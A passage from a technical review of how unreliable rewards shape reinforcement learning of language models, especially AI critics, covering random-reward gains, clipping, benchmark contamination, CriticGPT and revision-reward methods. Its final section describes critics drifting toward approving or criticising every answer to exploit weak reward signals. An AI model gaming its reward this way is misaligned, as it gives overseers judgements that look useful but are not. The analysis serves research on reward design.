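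*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem. The standard chat template, which wraps a question in dialogue markers, substantially lowered the untrained model's score. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought the model back to its score without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related criticism of several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. They argue that a trained model should at least beat what its starting model achieves with ordinary prompting, such as a few worked examples.

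### The effect of clipping

Prompting can show that a model already had an ability, but not how training with random rewards brought it out. Shao and colleagues first conjectured that clipping was responsible, then made it their main explanation in the revised version of February 2026.

Clipping acts on ρ, the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. Under a random reward, upward and downward pushes on a token balance on average as long as ρ stays between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Above that range, clipping removes the upward pushes and leaves the downward ones. Below it, the reverse happens. The average gradient for a token is therefore

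$$\mu \times \begin{cases} \nabla\rho & \text{if } \rho < 1-\varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon \le \rho \le 1+\varepsilon \\ -\nabla\rho & \text{if } \rho > 1+\varepsilon \end{cases}$$

where μ is a positive number that depends on the spread of the advantages. With ε = 0.2, a token with an old probability of 0.02 meets the downward push once its probability passes 0.024. A token that started at 0.85 would have to pass 1.02, which is impossible, so it can only ever receive the upward push. Over many updates, the model should come to favour what it already tends to write.

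To test this, Shao and colleagues removed clipping by deleting it from the code, using larger batches for each update, or generating fewer outputs at a time. The last two methods leave only one update per batch of outputs, so ρ never leaves the range. The random reward raised accuracy by about 21 points with clipping, but without it accuracy did not improve meaningfully on average across several seeds.

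Some individual runs with clipping deleted from the code reached high accuracy by chance. The runs with changed batch sizes varied less, but they made only an eighth as many updates, which could by itself explain why they didn't improve.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute the explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They derive an upper bound on the size of the clipping term, find that the bound shrinks as the training steps get smaller, and conclude that clipping supplies no meaningful learning signal. They argue that clipping lowers entropy and makes the model more confident, which doesn't by itself make it more accurate.

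The two accounts overlap, since in both of them clipping concentrates the model on its most likely outputs. The results for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B are consistent with either account. Its most common habit was writing code, which it did badly, and the random reward was the only one that didn't improve it. A bound on a single step also doesn't rule out a small bias that builds up over hundreds of steps.

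The larger disagreement is about which models improve. Chen and colleagues report gains from random rewards in Qwen2.5-Math, QwQ (another Alibaba model) and Llama models. Some of the models they tested were distilled, meaning trained on another model's outputs, so a gain in one Llama model need not contradict a failure in another. They also cite Oertell and colleagues (2025), who found that random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

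### Test questions seen in pretraining

If a model has already seen the test problems with their solutions, any training that makes it more confident could help it recite them. Wu and colleagues tested for prior exposure by giving models the first 60 per cent of each problem and checking whether they reproduced the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
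| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6 per cent of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4 per cent for Llama. This is strong evidence that Qwen's pretraining data contained much of the test.

The gains from spurious rewards follow a similar pattern. On AIME 2024, Shao and colleagues found that the random and incorrect-label rewards each added 10.2 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score. On AIME 2025, whose questions appeared after the model's release, every reward except the true one changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each year's test has only 30 questions, so the smaller changes are weak evidence of any effect.

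Wu and colleagues then built a test that no model could have seen. A program generated arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions with five steps of calculation, or on 700 with ten steps, and tested it on 300 others of the same length. A reward of exactly 1 would have been too rare to learn from, so the true reward gave partial credit for close answers:

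$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

Here a is the model's answer, b the correct one and ϵ a small constant that prevents division by zero.

With the true reward, the model improved steadily and passed the starting model's best score in 16 attempts. The random reward gave at most small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and these faded on ten-step problems. A reward that favoured wrong answers quickly ruined performance. Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains on MATH-500 come mainly from contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data.

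However, the arithmetic test does not isolate contamination, because long calculations with decimals differ from competition problems in many ways. For example, habits such as writing code that never runs may be less useful for those calculations. Shao and colleagues also point out that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate on familiar problems with different numbers, which recitation alone cannot explain. But the model stops writing code when a problem is retold as a different story, so this habit may depend on having seen problems of the same form.

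Wu and colleagues found that spurious rewards barely improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a version of the model with further training, even though it presumably saw the same test questions in pretraining. It already handles the chat template well, so it had less performance to recover.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorisation inside the network and identifies layers that it argues cause a switch from reasoning to recall during training with spurious rewards. It treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This makes the evidence partly circular, because questions the model had learned to solve by a better method would also count as leaked.

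These explanations can all be partly right. Clipping may push the model towards its most likely outputs, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 include well-formatted answers, useful code and memorized solutions. There is very strong evidence that the test is contaminated, but weaker evidence that contamination accounts for most of the gain. If other teams reproduced the gains reported in Llama models, that would count against contamination being the main cause.

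### When the best reward model depends on the starting model

Random rewards are an extreme case. Razin and colleagues tested their theorems with more realistic errors by pairing each of several starting models with each learned reward model.

Their first experiments kept the starting model fixed. They gave Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, supervised training and then trained it as an assistant with RLOO, an algorithm that, like GRPO, compares outputs for the same prompt. They treated the scores of a separate reward model, ArmoRM, as true quality. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the starting model's own outputs and outputs from other models. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, so it had 100 per cent accuracy but its scores had low variance.

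After one pass through the data, the increase in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the rewards and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' outputs. The average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, one of them designed to be accurate but produce slow learning, so the negative value is weak evidence about ordinary reward models. In the first few passes, training on some imperfect reward models increased true quality more than training on ArmoRM itself, but with longer training the gains levelled off sooner and true quality could fall.

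The second set also varied the starting model. It combined Pythia and Llama-3.2 models with four public reward models, whose scores on the RewardBench benchmark ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. Razin and colleagues put all the rewards on the same scale and repeated each combination three times. The reward model that produced the largest gain in true quality differed between starting models and was not always the most accurate.

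RM-Gemma-2B, the reward model with the lowest benchmark score, had the highest variance for every starting model. Training with it produced the largest increases in the rewards it assigned, but not in true quality, because it was inaccurate.

This experiment is closer to preference training of a critic than *Spurious Rewards* is, because its rewards come from trained reward models. It shows that developers should test a reward model on outputs from the critic they plan to train. How harm changes with the error rate remains unclear, because the public reward models also differ in size, training data and kinds of error.

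### A random reward that did nothing

A random reward is also useful as a control. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) used one this way after teaching models to reason in Greek. After supervised training, the model failed to give its answer in the requested format in about a quarter of cases, and it sometimes put answers in the part of the output reserved for reasoning.

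The team then applied reinforcement learning with a checkable reward to a model based on Alibaba's Qwen3.6. The rate of missing formats fell from 24 to 2.5 per cent, and the rate of leaked answers fell from 3.5 to 0 per cent. Both rates stayed flat in the control run with a random reward, so the improvement came from what the reward measured and not just from further training.

The flat control also limits where the clipping explanation applies. The model already used the right format about 76 per cent of the time, so if clipping generally pushes a model towards its common behaviour, correct formatting should have become more common. Perhaps the run was too short or clipping too rare for the effect to appear. The control also shows that random rewards do not always improve a Qwen model.

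Kirouane and Petrocheilos also measured how much results vary by chance. They ran the same supervised training three times, changing only the seed, and average accuracy was 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 per cent. This spread of 7.7 points was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured. It coincidentally equals the gap between the true and random rewards for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

### Designing a combined experiment for critics

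None of these experiments trained a critic, and none tested different starting models across a controlled range of error rates. *Spurious Rewards* has the closest design, with ten starting models and five rewards, but it varied the kind of reward rather than the error rate. A similar experiment for critics could train each starting model at each of several error rates.

The rows should include at least two model families, each with a light and a heavier round of SFT. With only one family, an experimenter cannot separate the effect of the reward from that of the family's existing behavior. A reward for writing Python improved the Qwen2.5-Math models but not the others, so a team that tested only Qwen2.5-Math might have recommended the reward for all models. The ICML 2026 summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including spurious rewards as controls.

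An experimenter could vary the columns by flipping 0, 10, 20, 40 and 50 per cent of right-or-wrong rewards at random. The factor 1 − a − b is then 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, and the last column is the random-reward control. A second grid could use fixed wrong labels, and a third could use a reward for a particular fault, such as inventing extra bugs. The theory predicts that both kinds of error do much more harm than random flips at the same rate.

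A critic's equivalent of the Python habit could be calling most answers wrong. If most of the test answers were in fact wrong, a random reward that strengthened this habit would raise the critic's accuracy without improving its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The test set should therefore contain equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The problems should also be newer than every starting model, or a critic could judge an answer by comparing it with a remembered solution.

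Let Q(s, e) be the quality of the critic trained from starting model s with error rate e, measured independently of the reward. The harm done by the errors is

$$H(s,e) = Q(s,0) - Q(s,e)$$

and the interaction is the difference in harm between two starting models, H(weak, e) − H(strong, e). The answer can depend on the scale. In the earlier example with a KL penalty, random errors lowered the weak critic's success rate from about 7 to 4 per cent and the stronger critic's from 65 to 50. The stronger critic lost more percentage points, but the weak one lost a larger share of its successes, and the odds fell by the same factor for both. An experimenter should choose the scale before seeing the results.

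Detecting an interaction also takes many runs, because it compares four averages instead of two. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ the interaction to detect, the number of runs needed in each cell is about

$$n \approx 4\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

for a 90 per cent chance of finding it at the usual 5 per cent significance level. This is twice the number that Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate for a simple comparison of two recipes. With their σ of 4.4 points, an interaction of 10 points needs about 9 runs per cell and one of 6.3 points about 21. Their σ comes from only three runs, so a pilot study should estimate it for critics first.

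A grid of four starting models and five error rates, with nine runs per cell, would require 180 runs. Each run in *Spurious Rewards* took about 24 hours on eight A100 GPUs, so 180 similar runs would need about 35,000 GPU hours. Critics with a revision reward would need more, because another model has to revise an answer for every critique, but the total would probably still be well below the million GPU hours that Kang and colleagues used for their study of starting models.

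## Critics trained against a model of human preferences

A critic trained against a reward model of human preferences is the closest counterpart to an RLHF-trained assistant. The main example is OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024. In 2022, another OpenAI team trained critics by imitation alone.

### Supervised critics and agreement between raters

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained critics to point out flaws in short summaries. Evaluators who saw eight model-written critiques of a summary found about 50 per cent more flaws than evaluators who worked alone. The team also asked people to write summaries with a deliberate, subtle flaw. Evaluators found that flaw 27 per cent of the time without help and 45 per cent with help.

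People still wrote more helpful critiques than the best model did. Saunders and colleagues call their models under-optimised because they were trained only with SFT, whereas reinforcement learning had greatly improved the InstructGPT assistants. They did take a small step towards reinforcement learning by also training their model to predict whether labellers would find a critique helpful. They used this prediction, much like a reward model's score, to pick the best of several critiques. Picking from more candidates led to better revised answers, though the results were noisy.

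The reliability of a preference reward depends on the people who make the comparisons. Saunders and colleagues report that labellers agreed about 75 per cent of the time when comparing critiques, no more often than when comparing answers. Two earlier OpenAI papers report similar agreement rates, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) for summaries of online posts and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) for InstructGPT's responses.

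| What people compared | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries (2020) | Labellers with each other, in the training data | 72% |
| Summaries (2020) | Labellers with researchers | 77 ± 2% |
| Summaries (2020) | Researchers with each other | 73 ± 4% |
| InstructGPT responses | Labellers who produced the training data | 72.6 ± 1.5% |
| InstructGPT responses | Labellers who did not | 77.3 ± 1.3% |
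| Topic-based summaries (2022) | Labellers with each other | about 75% |
| Critiques of those summaries (2022) | Labellers with each other | about 75% |

If two raters are each right with probability c and make independent mistakes, they agree with probability c² + (1 − c)², so raters who agree 75 per cent of the time are each right about 85 per cent of the time. The 2020 paper allows a rough check of the independence assumption. Taking the majority view of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. If mistakes were independent and labellers and researchers were equally accurate, it would have risen to 78 per cent.

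Mistakes that most raters share would not show up in these figures, because the raters would agree on them. Such mistakes may be more common with critiques. Saunders and colleagues warn that people may be unable to tell a misleading critique of a good answer from a good critique of a poor answer.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues tried to make critiques easier to judge by telling raters about a bug in advance. As with the list function, a contractor inserted a subtle bug into a ChatGPT answer, then described it as if reviewing the code. Contractors also tested each bug on an existing critic, aiming for bugs it missed at least once in three attempts.

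The same contractor then compared four critiques of the edited code, three by models and one made from the contractor's own description. The contractor recorded whether each critique found the inserted bug, missed anything severe, nitpicked or invented a problem, and rated how good it was overall. The reward model learned to predict only the overall ranking. Contractors usually rated their own descriptions more highly than independent raters did, which is a small systematic error in the training data.

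The team mixed these comparisons with as much ChatGPT preference data as its compute budget allowed. It then trained the critic with PPO on the tasks from the reward model's training set. The critic and its reward model both started from the same checkpoint as ChatGPT. Comparing the critic with ChatGPT therefore holds the pretrained model fixed, but the critic and its reward model may share weaknesses.

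Contractors preferred the finished critic's critiques to human ones more than 80 per cent of the time on inserted bugs. On natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made and a human rater had already caught, they preferred its critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time, and also preferred them to ChatGPT's 63 per cent of the time. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each task.

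### The effect of pretraining scale

McAleese and colleagues trained critics from starting models with different amounts of pretraining compute, up to that of GPT-4. Larger critics missed fewer inserted bugs. At every scale, contractors preferred the trained critic to a ChatGPT model of the same size that was only prompted for a critique. The team extended ChatGPT's trend and estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times more pretraining compute to match the critic.

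McAleese and colleagues do not state whether the smaller critics also had smaller reward models. If so, the improvement with scale combines the effects of a better starting model and a better reward. The gold-reward experiments isolated the effect of the reward model by keeping the policy's size fixed, and larger reward models produced better policies.

The estimate of 30 times also applies only to inserted bugs, which the critic had trained on and ChatGPT had not. For much of the training data, contractors had picked bugs that ChatGPT sometimes missed. If they picked the test bugs the same way, the comparison would make ChatGPT look worse than it is. They had also picked other bugs to be hard for an early CriticGPT, which may partly offset this effect. On natural bugs, the critic without its final search step could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT, so the same calculation for those bugs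 might show no advantage.

OpenAI's results do not support predicting a critic's performance from the starting model's ability to recognise flawed answers. *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that, for summaries, OpenAI's models were better at recognising flawed answers than at explaining the flaws, and that this gap did not shrink in larger models. On artificial tasks, Saunders and colleagues found the same pattern for a logic puzzle but the reverse for addition and reading-comprehension questions. McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to detect edited code. In the tenth of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54 per cent of the time.

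### Training without inserted bugs

The most direct evidence about reward reliability comes from critics that McAleese and colleagues trained only on comparisons of critiques of unmodified code. Contractors agreed less often about these critiques because they had no known bug to guide their judgement. The resulting critics did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs. The team suspects that lower agreement led to a worse reward model, which led to a worse critic.

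That explanation is plausible, but removing the inserted bugs changed several other things:

- **Fewer flaws.** Many unmodified answers have no severe bug, so their critiques teach the reward model little about finding one.
- **Easier bugs.** Natural bugs were less severe and easier for people to find than inserted ones.
- **Less data.** Dividing the total token counts by the averages gives about 7,300 edited answers and 5,700 unmodified ones. Unless the team replaced the missing data, the reward model had less than half as many answers to learn from.
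- **No human critiques.** Only the comparisons for edited code included a contractor's description, so the reward model lost its examples of accurate human feedback.
- **Different practice tasks.** PPO drew its tasks from the reward model's training set, so the critic probably also practised on less buggy code.

GPT-4, rather than people, judged these critics, following the same evaluation procedure. The team thought the gap was too large to need human ratings. GPT-4 might share some weaknesses with critics from the same family of models, though it is hard to see why this would favour the critics trained on inserted bugs.

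An experiment could isolate the effect of rater agreement by giving all raters the same code and critiques but showing only half of them the bug description. The developer would then train one reward model on each group's rankings and one critic against each reward model. Any difference between the critics would come from the raters' extra information.

Raters who know about one bug can agree more on whether a critique found it, but pay less attention to other problems. McAleese and colleagues observed that the critic learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. A reward that is more consistent but covers fewer kinds of bug can therefore narrow the range of errors the critic reports.

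### Real bugs and invented ones

The ChatGPT model in most of these comparisons had trained on much more data, and with more compute, than the critic. For a fairer test, McAleese and colleagues trained another ChatGPT model, with its own reward model, on a subset of the usual data. They matched its training length and settings more closely to the critic's and chose the version of this model that found the most inserted bugs on validation tasks. On natural bugs, the critic still found more real problems and made fewer false or trivial claims than this model.

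This is good evidence that the critique data helped, because the starting checkpoint was the same and the compute was similar, but it doesn't measure the harm from reward errors. The ChatGPT reward model learned mostly from comparisons of ordinary answers, so it may have scored those accurately and still scored critiques poorly.

Compared with the full version of ChatGPT, the critic made fewer false claims but could miss more natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute this to the critic's caution and shorter training. They found the same trade-off throughout the project. Critiques with more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. Models that invented bugs more often also found more real ones.

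The reward model affects how a critic balances missed bugs against invented ones, because each overall ranking reflects how the rater weighed the two. The team added a search step to adjust this balance after training. The search makes the critic begin a comment by quoting part of the code, samples four continuations and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. After four rounds, it has 28 critiques and picks the one with the highest sum of the reward model's score and a fixed bonus per comment. A larger bonus produces longer critiques, which find more bugs but also contain more false claims.

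This search optimises further against the same reward model. Picking the best of 28 independent critiques would add a KL divergence of about 2.4, so the extra optimisation is modest. Performance generally improved on both inserted and natural bugs, which suggests that the reward model was still useful at that point. But the team did not publish human ratings from successive stages of PPO, so it is unclear how much longer training could have continued before quality fell.

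Searching with a good reward model doesn't replace training the critic. With the same search and reward model, ChatGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques but never made as few false claims as CriticGPT did.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique often deleted some of its comments, and their final critiques contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own. In a separate test, contractors had to choose which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, and their choices were checked against a test suite. Critiques from an early model as large as GPT-4 did not significantly improve their choices. The fact that people prefer a critique therefore does not prove that it helps them judge the answer.

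### Filtering preferences by the quality of revisions

Human comparisons are expensive, and according to *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, their quality is also uncertain. In *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replaced the human raters with GPT-4 but kept the other stages: SFT, a reward model trained on preferences, and PPO. Their method, MultiCritique, tests reward reliability more cleanly than the CriticGPT experiment that had no inserted bugs.

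Four language models critiqued each answer. GPT-4 then graded every point in their critiques and combined the accurate points into a single critique. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 32,000 of these combined critiques. The reward model trained on pairs of critiques whose total error scores differed by more than 5.

GPT-4's grades contain mistakes, so the team filtered the pairs. Four small models each revised the answer eight times using each critique, and the team kept a pair only if the preferred critique led to better revisions on average. An existing reward model scored the revisions, except in mathematics, where they were scored by whether they matched the correct answer. This left 19,700 pairs. The team used the revisions only to check the preferences, not to reward the critic directly.

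The table shows the results on CriticEval, a benchmark of critiques. GPT-4 gave the two quality scores, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Critic | Correlation with human scores of the answers | Critique quality | Correct revisions in maths and code | Revision quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 58.2 | 5.71 | 19.3% | 5.78 |
| SFT, then PPO with filtered pairs | 63.3 | 6.07 | 19.3% | 6.33 |
| SFT, then PPO with unfiltered pairs | 63.1 | 4.84 | 18.8% | 5.99 |

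Starting from the same SFT model, PPO raised critique quality with the filtered preference pairs and lowered it well below the starting level with the unfiltered ones. GPT-4 supplied both the original preferences and the quality scores, but a shared bias would, if anything, have favoured the critic trained with unfiltered pairs. Despite its lower critique quality, that critic improved on the SFT model in two of the four measures.

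Lan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning becomes unstable without the filter. They report one result for each condition, so a single bad PPO run could account for part of the difference. The filter also removes pairs of about equally useful critiques, even if GPT-4 ranked them correctly.

Results by subject also fit the view that a more reliable reward helps more. PPO raised critique quality by 1.0 to 1.1 points on mathematics, where the filter used correct answers. On code, where the filter relied on a reward model, the changes were +0.15 and −0.23. Mathematics and code differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

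The starting model mattered more than PPO in this experiment. SFT on the combined critiques raised quality from 3.73 to 5.71, and PPO with the filtered pairs added 0.36. The team did not try PPO without SFT, so these figures do not show how much of PPO's gain depended on SFT.

### Human critiques as a reference

In two papers from 2026, the critics are judges that compare two answers, write a critique and name the better answer. The papers compare each critique with one that a person wrote about the same answers, instead of asking people to rank the critiques. The human critiques come from *HelpSteer3* (2025), a public dataset with written feedback from more than 7,000 annotators.

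Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, give a judge a reward of 1 for the right verdict and add a bonus if the main points of its critique overlap enough with those of a human critique. To choose this measure, they labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or not. GPT-5-mini matched these labels 49 per cent of the time when it assessed the critiques without help, and 86 per cent of the time when it measured their overlap with a human critique instead. The sample is small, but as with CriticGPT's inserted bugs, a human reference made the critiques much easier to assess.

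Most preference datasets have no written critiques, so Wang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the reward where no human critique exists. When they froze the reward model during reinforcement learning, its accuracy gradually fell as the judge's critiques changed. When they kept retraining it on the judge's latest critiques, its accuracy stayed high and the judge performed better. This is direct evidence from critique training that a learned reward can become less reliable as the policy moves away from its starting point.

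The bonus improved verdicts by about 1.9 percentage points, not the 3.2 the paper reports. The paper gives averages over seven benchmarks of 64.8 per cent with the bonus and 61.6 per cent without it, but the seven scores it lists with the bonus average only 63.4 per cent.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, use human critiques in more detail. One model learns from them to list the key points that a good critique should cover, and another checks whether the judge's critique states each point correctly, leaves it out or gets it wrong. If m points are correct, u missing and e wrong, the critique scores

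$$\frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

A wrong point therefore costs more than a missing one. Of the 60,000 training comparisons, 12,000 had human critiques.

When Li and colleagues removed this score from the reward for a 12-billion-parameter judge, the share of correct verdicts that came with unreliable critiques rose from 17.1 to 25.8 per cent, while average verdict accuracy fell by only about 2 points. GPT-5.5 classified critiques as unreliable by comparing them with human ones. This comparison resembles what the reward measures, so it may overstate the improvement. In a more independent test, two other models revised answers using the judge's critiques, and the answers improved more than with critiques from the other methods.

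Keeping part of the reward fixed also hurt this method, but probably for a different reason. When Li and colleagues froze the model that lists the key points, average accuracy fell to 66.7 per cent, slightly below the 67.4 per cent of a judge trained only on verdicts and format. The model that checks the critiques stayed fixed in every run and remained accurate. Key points learned from one dataset probably did not suit the other kinds of question in the training set.

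Li and colleagues also tried two starting models. Compared with training on verdicts and format alone, their full method raised average accuracy by 3.3 points for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and by 2.9 points for the larger Gemma 3 model, so the better reward helped both about equally. The models had similar accuracy before training (62.9 and 63.1 per cent), so the comparison does not test whether a clearly weaker starting model would benefit more.

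## Critics rewarded when the revised answer succeeds

A revision reward credits a critic when another model (the reviser) then gets the answer right, so it does not require people to rank or write critiques. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues took an early step toward this approach with *RL4F* (2023). In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) describe RL4F as first training a critic on critiques that people wrote or a program generated, then training it to improve a frozen model's revised outputs.

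### How often one revision ranks two critiques wrongly

Even when the final answer is checked accurately, a critic can get the wrong reward, because the reviser may ignore a good critique or fix the answer by itself after a bad one. In a simulation, Xie and colleagues set the rate of correct answers at 30 per cent for a strong critic and 15 per cent for a weak one. If good and bad critiques lead to correct answers at those rates, 70 per cent of good critiques go unrewarded and 15 per cent of bad ones are rewarded.

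If a revision succeeds 30 per cent of the time after the good critique and 15 per cent after the bad one, then with one revision per critique, only the good critique's revision succeeds in 0.30 × 0.85 = 25.5 per cent of comparisons, and only the bad critique's in 0.70 × 0.15 = 10.5 per cent. The two critiques tie in the remaining 64 per cent, usually because both revisions fail. Using more revisions per critique makes the comparison more reliable, but reliability improves slowly.

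| Revisions per critique | Good critique scores higher | Tie | Bad critique scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 64.0% | 10.5% |
| 8 | 66.7% | 18.6% | 14.7% |
| 32 | 90.5% | 4.2% | 5.3% |

Wrong rankings become more common between one and eight revisions because there are fewer ties. But the share of wrong rankings among comparisons that produce a winner falls from 29 to 18 and then to 6 per cent.

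When one revision decides a comparison, it picks the better critique 71 per cent of the time, less often than the roughly 85 per cent estimated earlier for a human rater. But the reviser's random errors are independent and average out over a long run, whereas an RLHF reward model repeats any mistake it has learned from its raters. Averaging would not remove a systematic reward error, such as the reviser consistently misreading a certain kind of good critique.

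### What each stage of CTRL contributed

Xie and colleagues' method, CTRL, starts from Qwen2.5-Coder, an open programming model with 32 billion parameters, and uses a frozen copy of it as the reviser. To create supervised examples, they ran the model's solutions against unit tests and gave the model a hint based on the result. The hints recommended brief praise for solutions that passed and a fresh start for those that failed completely. For partial failures, they gave a failing input with the expected and actual outputs. The model used the hint to write a critique, and the team discarded critiques that mentioned the hint. They then trained the critic to write the same critiques without the hints or any test results.

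GRPO then trained the critic on 18,820 programming problems, with eight critiques in each group. The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of competition problems. Macro F1 measures discrimination, which is how well the critic tells passing solutions from failing ones. For each of these two classes, F1 combines how often the critic is right when it assigns a solution to the class with how many of the solutions in that class it catches. Macro F1 is the average of the two scores.

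| Source of the critique | Success after revision | Wrong solutions made right | Right solutions made wrong | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critique | 7.88% | – | – | – |
| Untrained model | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% | 61.19 |
| Critic after SFT | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% | 68.55 |
| Critic after SFT and GRPO | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% | 69.10 |
| Untrained model that sees the test results | 11.76% | 3.88% | 0.00% | – |

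SFT produced 93 per cent of the total gain in discrimination but did not raise the success rate above the untrained critic's, because it increased repairs and damage equally, by 1.2 percentage points each. After a critique from the SFT critic, the reviser broke 38 per cent of the solutions that had been right. GRPO then raised the success rate by 3.4 points, and about two thirds of that gain came from reducing this damage. The final critic helped as much as an untrained model that could see the test results.

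Damage fell a lot even though macro F1 hardly changed. GRPO raised the F1 score for one class of solution from 41.26 to 45.02 and lowered it for the other from 95.54 to 93.19. The paper labels the class that improved as failing solutions, but if only about 8 per cent of the solutions pass, scores this far apart are possible only if the labels are reversed. In that case, the critic became better at recognising correct solutions, which would explain the reduced damage.

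The critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger reviser that it had not trained with. One critique from CTRL raised GPT-4o's success on CodeContests from 20.61 to 23.03 per cent, and five rounds raised it to 25.45 per cent. With the original reviser, one critique produced smaller gains on two other programming tests, of 2.7 and 1.0 points.

Xie and colleagues do not report running GRPO without the supervised stage, so their results do not show whether the critic needed that stage. Zheng and colleagues compared PPO with and without SFT for chat assistants and found that PPO failed without it.

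The evidence on the size of the starting model is also limited. Xie and colleagues first tested untrained critics of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and gave them test results. The largest improved the success of a reviser of its own size by 50 per cent, while the smallest often made revisers worse, so the team trained only the 32-billion-parameter critic. But the reported percentages all match whole numbers of problems out of 9, 10 or 11, so each probably reflects a change of at most five solved problems.

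### Gradient variance and the trouble with PPO

The gradient of the critic's expected reward depends on every critique that the critic might write and every revision that might follow. Let z be the problem with its first solution, Q the critic and π the reviser. Xie and colleagues write the gradient as

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_y R(y) \sum_c \nabla Q(c\mid z)\,\pi(y\mid z,c)$$

where c is a critique and y a revision. They argue that the variance of an estimate of this gradient is proportional to the number of possible revisions times the number of possible critiques. This is only a loose argument, since texts that the models almost never write contribute almost nothing to the variance.

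A standard decomposition gives a more useful measure. If critique c leads to success with probability $q_c$, and the reward is the average over N independent revisions, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathrm{Var}_c(q_c) + \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[q_c(1-q_c)\big]$$

The first term comes from real differences between critiques, and the second from the reviser's luck. In the example with success rates of 30 and 15 per cent and equal numbers of good and bad critiques, the terms are 0.006 and 0.169 for a single revision, so luck accounts for 97 per cent of the variance. With eight revisions, it still accounts for 79 per cent.

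GRPO compares critiques of the same solution, which removes another source of variance, the difference in difficulty between problems. It doesn't remove the variance from the reviser, which can succeed or fail by chance after the same critique. In an appendix, Xie and colleagues say PPO was unstable for their critic because a critique's quality depends on its accuracy, completeness and constructiveness together, so it is hard for a value model to learn which words led to the reward. Their evidence is one curve of the value model's average prediction during training, and they give no benchmark score for a critic trained with PPO.

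PPO has worked for RLHF assistants and for CriticGPT. One likely reason is that a reward model gives the same critique the same score every time, so the value model has a steadier target to predict.

### Critics that approve or criticise too much

Xi and colleagues tracked how critics change during training with a revision reward. After SFT, they used three versions of the reward to train a critic based on Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The plain revision reward is 1 for a correct revised answer. The "change" reward subtracts 1 from that if the original answer was already correct. The "correction" reward is 1 for repairing a wrong answer, 0.2 for preserving a right one and 0 otherwise.

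The plain and change rewards made the critic too conservative. The reviser spoiled fewer right answers but repaired few additional wrong ones. With the correction reward, the reviser repaired more wrong answers but spoiled too many right ones. Under every version of the reward, the critic became better at judging either right or wrong answers and worse at judging the other kind.

A small calculation shows why this could happen. The answering model gets about 66 per cent of the GSM8K problems right. Suppose that critical feedback leads it to repair 15 per cent of its wrong answers and spoil 15 per cent of its right ones, and that it keeps any answer that the critic approves. The critic's average reward would then be:

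| Critic's behaviour | Plain revision reward | Correction reward | Verdict reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every answer | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| Criticises every answer | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Criticises only wrong answers | 0.71 | 0.18 | 1.00 |

A critic with perfect judgement earns the most in every column. But under the plain revision reward, it earns only 0.05 more than a critic that approves every answer, and chance variation in the reviser's results can easily hide that difference. Under the correction reward, it earns only 0.02 more than a critic that criticises every answer. A verdict reward makes the difference much larger.

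Xi and colleagues therefore train in two stages with their method, Critique-RL. The first stage uses only a verdict reward. The second adds 0.2 times the verdict reward to a plain revision reward, with a KL penalty for moving away from the model produced by the first stage. The next table averages their results over three mathematics datasets. In each column, the answering model and the critic are the same size.

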